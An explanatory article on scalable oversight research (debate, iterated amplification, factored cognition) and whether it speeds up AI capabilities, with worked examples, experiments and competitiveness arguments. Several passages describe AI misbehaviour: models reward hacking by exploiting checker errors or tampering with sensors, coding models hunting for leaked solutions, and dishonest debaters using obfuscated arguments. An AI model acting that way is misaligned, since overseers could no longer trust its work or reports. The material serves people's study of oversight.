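# Capability externalities of AI debate and iterated amplification research

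## What debate, amplification and factored cognition are, and what counts as a capability externality

Debate, iterated amplification and factored cognition are three related proposals for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Researchers at OpenAI and at Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out the basic ideas around 2018. All three belong to the field of scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines the field's problem as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. The common remedy is to have AI systems help with the supervision.

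One objection to that remedy is that a method for training models on harder work may well produce models that can do harder work, so research meant to make AI safer could bring dangerous systems closer. The usual term for this side effect is "capability externality".

### Where a training signal comes from

Machine learning requires a signal that separates good work from bad. Sometimes the developer supplies a correct answer as an example and adjusts the model to produce answers like it. In reinforcement learning, the signal is a score called the reward. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods need a person or program that can recognise a good attempt.

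OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) sorts tasks by who or what can do them or judge the results. A program can count the score in a game of Go. A person can label photographs, or watch a robot and judge how well it moved. Other tasks, such as designing a city's transit system or securing a large computer network, are too complex for one person to do or judge.

Suppose a regulator has one day to review a 300-page engineering report, which concludes that an old dam can stand for another thirty years. A developer wants to train a model to review such reports. The regulator could grade the model's reviews, but couldn't tell in a day whether a review was careful or merely read well. Waiting to see whether the dam holds would give a true training signal, but would take thirty years. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying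 weak experts*, describe such tasks as "beyond human scale". They warn that developers who lack a training signal often settle for a short-term stand-in, such as how satisfied users say they are.

Training a model hard on a proxy for the intended goal makes reward hacking more likely, in which the model earns high reward by exploiting errors in the reward without doing the task better. If a hurried regulator judges the model's answers, for example, the model might learn to write confidently and cite many page numbers.

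The signal is more reliable when a program can check whether the answer is correct, as in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. RLVR has made models much better at mathematics and coding. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the older method in which people's preferences supply the reward, notes that RLVR applies only to outputs that somebody can verify objectively, which excludes the regulator's question.

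Checkers also make mistakes. Code can pass every available test and still fail on inputs that the tests omit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a simple account of how such mistakes affect training. Let p_G be the probability that the model gives a correct answer, and p_H the probability that it gives a wrong answer which the checker accepts. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the average reward is p_G + p_H, and training pushes up this sum even if p_G falls. For example, if correct answers fall from 45% of attempts to 40% while accepted wrong answers rise from 5% to 25%, the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.65 even though the model is correct less often.

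Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from the training record (the prompts, the answers and the checker's verdicts) whether this is happening. Somebody has to audit a sample of answers to find out which are right. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that on hard problems leading coding models still look for a leaked solution instead of working one out. For code, an auditor can at least write more tests, but auditing the dam reviews requires someone who can tell a right review from a wrong one, and the regulator cannot do that alone.

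### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. The game would work as follows for the dam report.

1. Alice and Bob both receive the question: does the report support its conclusion?
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won. (The judge is the person or model that picks the winner of a debate or, in other schemes, decides whether an answer is acceptable.)
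5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training adjusts both to win more often.

Alice might answer yes. Bob answers no, because the flood estimate in chapter 9 leaves out the wettest year on record. Alice replies that appendix C adds that year back in. Bob names the row of appendix C where the figure should be but is missing. The regulator checks that row and settles the matter after reading perhaps two of the 300 pages.

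Debate relies on the conjecture that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and reinforcement learning should drive the models towards that strategy. Irving and colleagues treat the conjecture as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

Their theoretical case for optimism comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Suppose the judge is a quick procedure H that returns yes or no. Alone, H can settle only questions that a quick procedure can answer. If a model proposes an answer x to a question q and H checks it, the system can settle whether there is an x for which H(q, x) returns yes. Questions of this form make up the class NP. With an opponent, the question becomes whether some x survives every objection y,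 or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). If the number of turns can grow as a power of the question's length, debate with perfect play can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with memory limited to some power of the problem's length, however long it takes.

A sum shows how debate can help a judge check a claim that would take too long to verify directly. Suppose the dam report gives the total of 1,024 seepage readings, which the regulator has no time to add up. Alice states the total for each half of the list. If the grand total is false but the two half-totals add up to it, at least one of them is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again. After ten splits they are arguing about a single reading, which the regulator looks up. Irving and colleagues make the same argument using a count of prime numbers. They add that the theory is an analogy,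 since real models do not play perfectly and real judges are not algorithms.

The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image. The judge, a small neural network trained to guess digits from a handful of lit pixels, saw nothing at first. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. When the judge saw six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time, provided the player arguing for the false digit had to name it at the start and stick to it. When that player could change its answer, the judge was right 74.4% of the time.

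This is decent evidence that an honest player has an advantage in a game where nobody can forge the evidence. It is weaker evidence about training, because the players learned nothing and instead chose their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge. Debate also didn't give the players any new ability. The honest player knew the digit from the start, and debate gave the judge better access to that knowledge.

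Natural language is harder. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Buhl and colleagues discuss a different failure, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater could find in a reasonable amount of time. A dishonest debater can use one to force a draw. Buhl and colleagues base their safety argument on a newer form of debate designed to make this a losing strategy.

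The 2018 proposal uses debate to train models. After training, a user who asks about the dam gets the answer from step 2 without a debate, though the models could simulate one to strengthen their answers. In a separate line of work, several models exchange and revise answers to a user's question, usually with a vote at the end and no judge. Papers often call this "multi-agent debate", but "multi-agent discussion" is less confusing. It aims to improve the answer to that question and doesn't change any model's parameters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model by debate, with one player proposing solutions, the other criticising them, and a weaker model judging. They also distinguish their work from techniques that improve answers at the time of asking. A gain in accuracy from multi-agent discussion is therefore not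 evidence that debate training raises capability, or vice versa.

### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a human expert works with copies of the model being trained to answer questions too large for the expert to answer alone. Christiano and colleagues call the expert H, the model X, and the team of H and the copies Amplify^H(X). H splits a question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of X, and combines the results into an answer. The developers then train X to produce the team's answer by itself in one step. This stage is called distillation, which means training a model to produce directly what a slower or larger process produced. H then works with copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats. Because of the distillation stage, many authors call the scheme iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

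In the dam case, the regulator might begin with narrow questions, such as whether the flood estimate uses the full rainfall record and whether the laboratory tests on the concrete match the strength assumed in the stability calculation. After a round of distillation, X can directly assess whether the chapter on floods is sound. In the next round, the regulator delegates whole chapters and combines the assessments. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example, a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, of which H looks only at small parts.

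At first X answers at random, and H does all the work. After that, if things go well, the team is always a little better than X alone, and X keeps being trained to match it. The scheme assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than one copy. They don't have to do so efficiently, because X can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one. The final model has to match the team's answers, but it doesn't have to break problems down as the team did.

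The loop closely resembles expert iteration, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, except that it has no outside measure of success like winning a game. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the results. In 2018, it was an open question whether people could split and combine questions this way for real work, as the only experiments used toy algorithmic tasks.

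### Factored cognition

Amplification assumes that large problems can be broken into small ones. Ought's *Factored Cognition* project examines this assumption by studying whether people or models can solve hard problems by combining many small contributions from workers who do not know the overall context.

Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but its answer reaches you instantly. If each copy can delegate to 100 more copies, 10,101 people do about 2,500 hours of work in total, yet nobody spends more than fifteen minutes or sees more than a fragment of the problem. Some tasks could obviously be done this way, but it is much less clear that all intellectual work could. A reviewer who has spent a month on the dam report may notice that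 its chapters rest on different unstated assumptions, and it is hard to say which fifteen-minute task would have revealed this.

Factored cognition is a way of organising work among people, models or a mixture of both, and does not itself require any training. Ought's tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, uses the word "recipe" for a program that lays out how to split a task. It presents the approach as a step towards supervising a model's reasoning piece by piece, whereas ordinary training supervises only the final result. Factored cognition combined with distillation is iterated amplification. Debate is also closely related. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likens splitting a task into manageable pieces to the way a debate narrows to a claim that is easy to verify. However, a debate follows only the one branch of the argument that the two sides dispute.

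### What counts as a capability externality

A capability externality is an effect of safety research on the general abilities of AI systems, over and above its effect on safety. The term comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They imagine a researcher who tries to improve a model's score on a measure of safety. If the new model is also more capable in general, that gain is a capability externality. General capabilities here include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. Higher sales that come only from customers' trust in the model would not count as a capability externality.

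Hendrycks and Mazeika regard capability as having mixed effects on safety, not as bad in itself, because a more able model can avoid some accidents and cause others. One of their examples is truthfulness, a safety goal that overlaps with capability because the easiest way to make a model say more true things is to make it know more.

This difficulty is acute in scalable oversight. A model that finds more of the real errors in the dam report is easier to rely on and also better at engineering. The founders openly acknowledged this connection. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for wanting training signals on harder tasks. The first is that AI systems could then perform new tasks, and the second, which concerns safety, is that their goals could be better specified.

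Critics who say that this research "advances capabilities" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The mildest claim is that the technique raises capability. Researchers can test this by training the same starting model with and without the technique, using equal data and computing power, and comparing the results on tasks that neither version saw in training. The result depends on the baseline. Debate training may show a gain over training with a weak judge alone but none over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers would use where a checker exists. A real addition to what AI systems can do therefore has to appear on tasks without a checker, where performance is hardest to measure.

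A stronger claim is that safety research caused the gain. Benchmarks can't show this, because it depends on what would have happened without the research. Assessing it takes historical evidence about who published an idea first, whether the engineers who built a capable system drew on the safety work or arrived at the idea on their own, and how much later the same method would have appeared without that work. A resemblance between the two is weak evidence, because the safety work may have borrowed from capabilities research. Irving and colleagues, for example, pointed to the success of self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself, at Go, chess and the video game Dota 2, and expected debate to benefit from further progress in self-play. If others would soon have invented a technique anyway, the safety researchers did little to speed up AI, but they also deserve little credit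 for any safety the technique brings.

The third claim, that the capability gain outweighs the safety benefit, would count against doing the research at all. It presupposes the other two claims but does not follow from them. To support it, a critic has to estimate both the gain and the benefit, and the benefit is especially hard to estimate. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers measure a method's effect on a safety metric and on standard measures of general ability, and show that the balance between the two has improved. Advancing safety more than dangerous capabilities is also called differential progress.

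That advice is hard to apply to debate because the two measures overlap. Kenton and colleagues report the model's accuracy on mathematics problems, which a critic could count as a measure of either capability or oversight. They also report how well the judge's verdicts track the truth as training goes on, which is closer to a measure of oversight alone. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes a tight connection between many safety properties and general capability, so a safety score can rise simply because someone trained a larger model. It also reports that researchers find it difficult to predict which benchmarks will not have this problem.

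Capability could spill over from work on debate, amplification and factored cognition by five routes:

- Amplification and distillation could form a loop in which each model helps to train a more able successor.
- Methods for splitting up tasks could go into scaffolds, the programs that pass work between model calls, and let existing models complete longer jobs.
- Debate could supply a reward for tasks that no program can check, and so extend reinforcement learning to them.
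- Discussion among several models could produce more accurate answers than one model gives alone.
- Practice at winning over a judge could make models more persuasive in general, including when they are wrong.

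## Why these schemes were designed to be competitive

This research aimed for some of the capability that critics attribute to it. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 papers on debate and iterated amplification, wanted AI systems built with safe methods to perform as well as the unsafe ones people would otherwise build. He calls this property competitiveness, and by early 2017 he was arguing that developers would not stick to a safety method that lacked it.

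### The argument from competition

Christiano points out that a developer can easily avoid building a dangerous AI system by building something less useful, such as a spreadsheet. The important question is therefore how much usefulness the developer gives up for safety.

1. Whoever develops technology faster gains by it. Companies win customers, countries gain military strength, and in the long run the leader claims a larger share of the world's resources. Some of the pressure would remain even without rivals, because most people want to be richer next year. Christiano guessed that the problem would then be perhaps a third as large.
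2. If a safe system costs much more or does much less than an unsafe one, a developer who adopts it alone falls behind. The most capable systems then come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe.
3. Only an agreement to hold back could prevent this. Governments would struggle to enforce one at home and would struggle more abroad, since a country that handicapped its own industry could be overtaken.
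4. Society will pay something for safety, but a higher price makes agreement harder. Researchers should therefore try to bring the price down.
5. Ideally, then, every unsafe technique that developers use should have a safe version that works about as well.

Christiano applied the last step by picking a particular unsafe design and looking for a safe variant. One of his benchmarks, from March 2018, was a system that searches through long sequences of actions for those whose predicted results people would score highly. He expected a powerful version to learn to make results look good, for instance by tampering with the sensors people used to watch it. He wanted a system that worked nearly as well without behaving this way.

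He set a strict standard for "about as well". The overhead from safety should grow more slowly than the project, so that it shrinks towards zero as a proportion of the project's size. Suppose safety adds 10 units of overhead to a project of 100 units, and 100 units to a project of 10,000. The overhead falls from 10% to 1%, which meets the standard, but a constant 10% would not. He chose this standard partly because it is fairly easy to see whether a method could be competitive at all, and very hard to estimate how far an uncompetitive method will fall short. He accepted that the standard might be impossible to meet. It may also be stricter than a good outcome requires, since a society that can coordinate a little can accept a modest overhead.

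The extra burden of building an aligned AI system, one that tries to do what people want it to do, is usually called the alignment tax. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses. One is to get developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or agreements among them. The other is to reduce it, either by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align. Advancing an algorithm is ordinarily considered capabilities research, so on this view some capabilities research is also safety work.

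### The trade-off that amplification is meant to escape

The case for iterated amplification, or IDA, begins with a trade-off between alignment and capability. Suppose a developer wants to train an AI personal assistant. With broad methods, the developer rewards the assistant according to how satisfied the client is with the eventual results. The assistant can then discover strategies that no human assistant would think of, but satisfaction is only a proxy, so this can lead to reward hacking. With narrow methods, the assistant copies a human expert, or receives a reward for each small choice that the expert finds reasonable. This is much safer because the assistant stays within the range of known human behaviour, but for the same reason it can't become much better than the expert.

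IDA is meant to be as safe as narrow training and get the results of broad training. If imitation could produce an assistant almost as good as the expert, which was well beyond the imitation learning of 2018, the assistant would have no new abilities, but it would run faster than a person and the developer could copy it. An expert could then give one copy the client's calendar and another the household budget, and make better decisions than the expert could alone. Distillation would only have to imitate what this team does, and nobody would ever train a system to maximise the client's long-run satisfaction.

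This works only if the training step and the team each preserve alignment, and at least some experts can improve the team's results indefinitely by delegating. If any of these conditions fails, the trade-off returns.

Researchers are also tempted to drift back towards broad methods because those methods perform better. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, notes that Christiano's theoretical case relied heavily on the safety of imitation. Yet the language-model papers he and his colleagues later wrote added reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve performance. Those papers were mostly about human feedback in general, so they provide little evidence about whether amplification could work, but they do suggest that even safety-minded engineers will choose performance when it conflicts with imitation.

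### Cost of training and quality of the result

A method can be cheap to use and produce a mediocre system, or produce an excellent system at a ruinous price. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, therefore splits competitiveness in two:

- **Training competitiveness** asks whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could afford the method without throwing away the whole lead.
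- **Performance competitiveness** asks whether the finished system could do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

Training competitiveness depends on a team's lead over its competitors as well as on the method. A team two years ahead could adopt a safety procedure that adds six months and still be ahead, but a team with a three-month lead would fall behind. The definition also leaves out the cost of running the finished system. For IDA this should be no higher than usual, because the final product is an ordinary neural network trained in an unusual way.

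Hubinger thinks imitating people could be an efficient way to train a system for mainly intellectual tasks such as general decision-making, though probably not for fine motor control. How well the system would perform is harder to predict. With unlimited training, the model would match what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of people consulting other people, much like the one in Ought's thought experiment. Performance competitiveness therefore depends on the open question behind factored cognition. If some tasks require flashes of insight that no such tree can reproduce, amplification will fall short of other methods.

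A variant of amplification trains the model to win the team's approval instead of copying its answers. This could help, since people often recognise good ideas they would never have had. It could also reward ideas that merely sound good. Hubinger adds that if it takes a long time to discover that an idea is bad, the method will look more competitive than it is. In the dam report example, a model that wrote impressive but worthless reviews could seem to outperform its rivals for decades.

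Self-play has worked well in games, which is encouraging for training debaters, but those games need no human judge. People can judge only a limited number of debates, so the models would have to learn from far fewer games. A developer could train another model to predict the judge's verdicts, but the debaters might learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

Debate has a stronger theoretical result on performance than approval-based amplification. Hubinger cites a proof about a version of debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent. In this version, arbitrarily strong debaters could convince a quick judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes all of PSPACE and problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to check. The comparable result for approval-based amplification reaches only NP. But real debaters are never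 arbitrarily strong, and Hubinger allows that the difference may hardly matter in practice. The proof also gives no estimate of how good a system anyone could train for a given budget.

### When debate would stop being competitive

Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the original debate paper, who later joined the UK AI Security Institute, has described a more concrete way that debate could fail to be competitive. Debate training relies on human judgements, which are right most of the time on familiar kinds of question. Debaters may lead the judge to unfamiliar questions, on which people are much less reliable. Irving prefers a protocol that reports uncertainty when this happens. But he thinks the protocol isn't competitive if nearly all the questions on which people most need advice are unfamiliar and the debaters can't build up to them from judgements that people make well.

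Irving illustrates the point with physics. Suppose people have a theory like Newton's, which works within limits, and AI systems have found a better one that they can't explain to people even with the best oversight. The debaters may be able to show that a question falls outside the range where people have tested the old theory. The system would then decline to answer, even though the models could answer it with the better theory. Irving calls this a capability cap, and thinks it may well be tolerable if perfect answers aren't needed. But if rival AI systems use the better theory and it gives them a decisive edge in a conflict, a developer who can't use it will lose.

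Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, is less hopeful. He argues that in philosophy, people can see that their formal theories go wrong on some questions but cannot say exactly where the theories are right, and that adversaries would exploit this uncertainty. The disagreement matters for capability as well as safety, because a debate protocol that refuses every question its judges are not competent to assess has a substantial alignment tax and would give developers less new capability than the complexity proofs suggest.

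### Which gains are intended

When an AI system defends a particle accelerator design with physics that nobody can follow, its owners can, as Christiano once put it, either approve the design and see what happens or reject it and give up all such ideas for good. Scalable oversight is meant to let them find out whether the argument is sound. If it succeeds, they can use abilities that they previously could not direct or trust, which is the purpose of the work. A capability gain would be accidental if oversight didn't need it, for example if models trained to debate dam reports also became better at writing malicious software.

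An intended capability gain can still do harm, so any accounting of capability externalities should include it. Researchers can't remove it by being more careful, as they might with an accidental gain, because a version of debate that didn't help people use AI better on hard questions would have failed as oversight.

The capability gain from a scheme depends on what developers could do without it. Suppose reinforcement learning against a set of tests produces a model that solves 80% of some programming problems, and a safer method also reaches 80%. The safer method has not raised the frontier, which is the best performance anyone can get by any means. It still meets Christiano's definition of competitiveness, which only requires matching the best unsafe system.

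But he also wanted to train systems for tasks beyond human scale, such as laying out a city. When no other method can train a system for a task, there is no good unsafe system to match, so a working amplification scheme would extend what AI can do.

It is sometimes unclear whether oversight has given a model a new ability or drawn out one it already had. A model trained to please reviewers may already know enough to design a good transit system but never have been rewarded for doing so. The distinction matters for what the model knows internally, but the effect on the world depends on what people can get the model to do, and that has grown in both cases.

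### Whether a cheap safe method removes a reason to slow down

If AI systems were unreliable enough, people would not build them or would use them less. Making them reliable at little extra expense removes that deterrent. Christiano accepted much of this in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He described getting an AI system to do what its owner wants as one of the abilities that make the technology work, and so as a contribution to every other harm AI can cause. One of his examples was an authoritarian ruler, who today depends on many people's cooperation but might one day need only obedient machines.

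Nielsen (2025) goes further in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that the main danger is the power that superintelligent AI would confer and the dangerous technologies it would make easier to obtain, whether or not the AI itself goes out of control. On that view, a competitive scheme could succeed completely and still bring catastrophe closer. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) discusses a related "dangerous valley" problem, in which a developer accepts more risk from a deployment than is in society's interest. Partial progress on safety could cause this by making a system safe enough that its developer is willing to deploy it, but not safe enough for society. The paper suggests a licensing regime under which regulators could block particular deployments.

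Christiano replies that keeping AI unreliable is among the most harmful ways to gain time. Limiting computing power or the development of powerful models would gain the same time without raising the risk that AI systems take control from people. He also doesn't think developers will wait for a safe method, because many of them already reason that their systems are poorly understood but that others are building the same thing more recklessly. He judged that alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of a takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that if every alignment researcher excuses a small acceleration, the accelerations add up, and that early ones are especially harmful when progress is exponential.

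Christiano argued that giving up alignment research to slow AI progress would make no sense if the only benefit were more time for that same research. He said he could change his mind if the extra time were valuable for other reasons, such as governments writing better policy or institutions preparing for misuse. He thought such preparation was already making delay more valuable in 2023 than it had been two years earlier.

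The warning that developers will ignore an expensive safe method is strongest where a cheaper unsafe method does the same job. In programming, a developer who gives up reinforcement learning against tests will lose to one who doesn't. The warning is weaker for tasks that AI systems could be trained to do only with scalable oversight, because a developer who abstains has no equally capable rival until somebody makes the method work. Some pressure remains, since rivals might still sell systems trained on a poor proxy, and customers might not notice the difference. But the argument from competition gives the least reason to hurry on these tasks, where oversight research would add most to the frontier.

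## Amplification and distillation as a self-improvement loop

Each round of iterated amplification trains a model on answers that its previous version helped produce. If every round adds a little ability, the model contributes to its own improvement, which appeals to anyone who wants more capable AI, even if they don't care about oversight. At least one company has adopted iterated amplification by name as a route to superintelligence. However, it may not have needed safety researchers for the idea, because people working on board games devised almost the same loop.

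### The two loops

Let A(t) be the model after t rounds of training, and B(t) the slower, stronger process that the model learns to imitate.

| | Iterated amplification | Expert iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Build something stronger | B(t) = Amplify(overseer, A(t)) | B(t) = Search(reward, A(t)) |
| Train the model to imitate it | A(t+1) = Distill(B(t)) | A(t+1) = Distill(B(t)) |
| What makes an answer good | How the overseer splits questions and combines the results | An outside measure, such as winning a game |

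Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) illustrates amplification with a question-answering system that doesn't know whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person with a time limit asks the system how to measure solubility, then how much salt (360 grams) and sugar (2 kilograms) dissolve in a litre of water, and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Distillation would then train the system to give that answer immediately.

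*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. The "expert" is a tree search, which plays out many continuations from a position and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. The "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to predict the expert's choice without looking ahead. In each round the apprentice plays against itself, the expert picks moves in positions from those games, and a new apprentice learns from those moves. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search.

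Their results in Hex show how much each step can contribute. After training on the search's moves, the network played about as well as the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the network guided the search, the combination beat the unguided search in 97% of games. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but the guidance helped more than the extra simulations would have, since an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original. The final program, which started with no knowledge of strategy, defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion.

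How fast such a loop improves the model depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how far the new apprentice falls short of the expert. The loop stalls if the expert is no better than the apprentice or if training preserves none of the improvement.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known example of the loop is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. For any board position, its network estimates how likely a strong player is to choose each move and how likely the current player is to win. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes the training:

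1. Two copies of the network play 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones to explore and how good the resulting positions are.
2. Training shifts the network's move estimates towards the moves that the search favoured, and its winning estimates towards the actual results of the games.
3. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games.

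After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated Lee Sedol, 100 games to none. After 40 days and 29 million games, its network had stopped getting meaningfully better at predicting the search. With search, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. Distillation had therefore given the network a great deal of skill, but searching before each move still added more than 2,000 points.

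Christiano and colleagues stress that amplification uses no external reward. OpenAI says that amplification builds a training signal from scratch, whereas expert iteration reinforces an existing one.

That difference affects how far the success in Go carries over. AlphaGo Zero's search depends on the network's estimates, which may be wrong, but every game ends with a winner under rules that the network can't change. Commenters on Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) observed that somebody wins even if both players move at random, so the network can learn from real results from the start. A review of the dam report has no outcome decided by fixed rules. If the regulator and the model agree on a mistaken review, nothing in the loop shows that it is wrong. One participant in the discussion agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable, and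 gave this as part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments on amplification.

### How errors carry over between rounds

Suppose a model adds two numbers correctly 99% of the time. The overseer does no arithmetic but knows that the total of a list is the sum of the totals of its two halves.

In the first round, the overseer asks for the total of four numbers. The model adds the first pair, then the second pair, then the two subtotals. All three additions are right with probability 0.99³, or about 97.0%. Distillation then trains the model to total four numbers in one step. For simplicity, this example assumes that the distilled model is exactly as reliable as the three-step process.

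In the next round the list has eight numbers. The model totals each half in one step with 97.0% reliability and adds the two totals with 99% reliability, so its answer is right with probability 0.970² × 0.99, or about 93.2%. This equals 0.99⁷, because adding eight numbers takes seven additions, even though the model now appears to take only three steps. Each round changes the reliability from p to 0.99p². Reliability falls to 53% for 64 numbers and to about one correct answer in 29,000 attempts for 1,024 numbers.

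Distillation can add errors of its own. If it spoils another 1% of answers in each round, the model totals eight numbers correctly only 90.4% of the time. Distillation also removes the intermediate sums, so when the model gives a wrong total for eight numbers, the overseer can no longer see which addition failed.

These figures assume that errors never cancel out and that the model learns its teacher's mistakes. Real training may do better. If the mistakes are random, a model that sees many examples may learn the rule for addition and ignore them. The overseer can also ask three copies and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, this cuts the error rate per addition from 1% to about 0.03%, and the total of eight numbers comes out right 99.8% of the time, for three times the work.

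Neither remedy helps with a mistake that every copy makes. If the model never carries when two digits add up to exactly ten, every copy votes for the same wrong answer and distillation reproduces the error. An outside check is valuable here because a program that has the correct total can discard wrong answers before training, whatever caused them.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, ran a loop close to this example. They trained a small model on two million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, writing the digits in reverse order to make the task easier. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems one digit longer than before, then trained on its own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, even though they gave it no further correct answers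 and did not remove its wrong ones.

The same method failed on multiplication and on finding the shortest path through a maze because errors accumulated from round to round. It worked once the researchers filtered the training answers by length and by majority vote, neither of which requires knowing the right answer. So training a model on its own unchecked answers can extend its abilities, but how far depends on the task. The experiment also lacked an amplification step in Christiano's sense, because no overseer split up the problems. Each round relied on the model's ability to solve problems slightly harder than those it had practised.

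### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification itself on five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly:

- Given a shuffle of 64 items, say where one item ends up after many repetitions.
- Find the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables.
- Add up a function's values over all the binary strings that match a pattern.
- Find the distance between two points in a network of one-way links.
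- Given a collection of separate trees, find the label of the tree that contains a particular point.

A hand-written program stood in for the human overseer. For example, to find where item 5 ends up after twenty repetitions of the shuffle, the program queried the model for item 5's position after ten, then for where an item starting from that position ends up after ten more. Queries about a single shuffle returned the true answer.

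The model first learned to answer questions that the program could answer without help, then questions one step harder, and so on. Meanwhile, a second network learned to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers, and took over most of that work. As a result, training required only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the puzzle. An ordinary model trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

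Models trained with amplification learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as directly trained models, but needed about twice as much computation per question. OpenAI's stated goal was to match direct training with less information, not to surpass it. The experiments therefore show that a model can acquire an ability without anyone supplying finished answers, but not that amplification makes a model more capable than training on correct answers would, where such answers exist.

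The amounts of data are not directly comparable, because a correct answer gives the model one result, whereas an example of how to split a question shows it part of a method for solving all such questions. In a real application, examples of good splitting could be expensive, and the researchers expected to need many more of them. They still thought the advantage would persist, since splitting a task with help is easier than solving it alone.

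The puzzles also tied the model's answers to the truth more closely than the phrase "no external reward" suggests. The rules for splitting questions and the answers to the smallest questions were both correct, so they determined the right answer to every larger question. Nobody gave the model those larger answers, but any other set of answers would have contradicted something it had learned. But a regulator may divide up the dam report incorrectly, and the experiments did not test how well people split up real tasks.

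Errors carried over between levels. On the shuffle puzzle, the model was always somewhat less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate at each level than the model had been one level down. The losses stayed small over the few levels tested, and parts of the design helped limit them. The overseer program returned a question mark instead of a guess when subanswers conflicted, and the team used an average of recent versions of the model to keep its answers steady. The researchers moved on to larger puzzles once the model matched at least 85% of its training answers. That threshold measured agreement with the team, so by itself it could not reveal mistakes the two shared.

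### The loop in reasoning models

Developers of language models now use something close to expert iteration to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that rewarding the final output was enough for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, to learn to write intermediate steps, backtrack and correct itself.

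If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of its attempts, twenty independent attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one correct answer, which a checking program can pick out. The model with twenty attempts and a checker is therefore a much stronger problem-solver than the model with one attempt. Training reinforces the successful attempts, so the model succeeds more often on its first try, and the developers can move on to harder problems. This is closer to expert iteration than to amplification, because the checker determines which attempts succeed, just as the rules of Go determine who wins.

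A recent example is MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI, 2026), which scored 97.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians. Microsoft AI trained the model from scratch, without distillation from other companies' models. The report describes a long, log-linear improvement during reinforcement learning, which means that each equal gain in performance takes a constant multiple of the effort needed for the previous one. The loop keeps improving the model, but each gain takes more effort than the last, so this is not evidence of a model that improves itself faster and faster.

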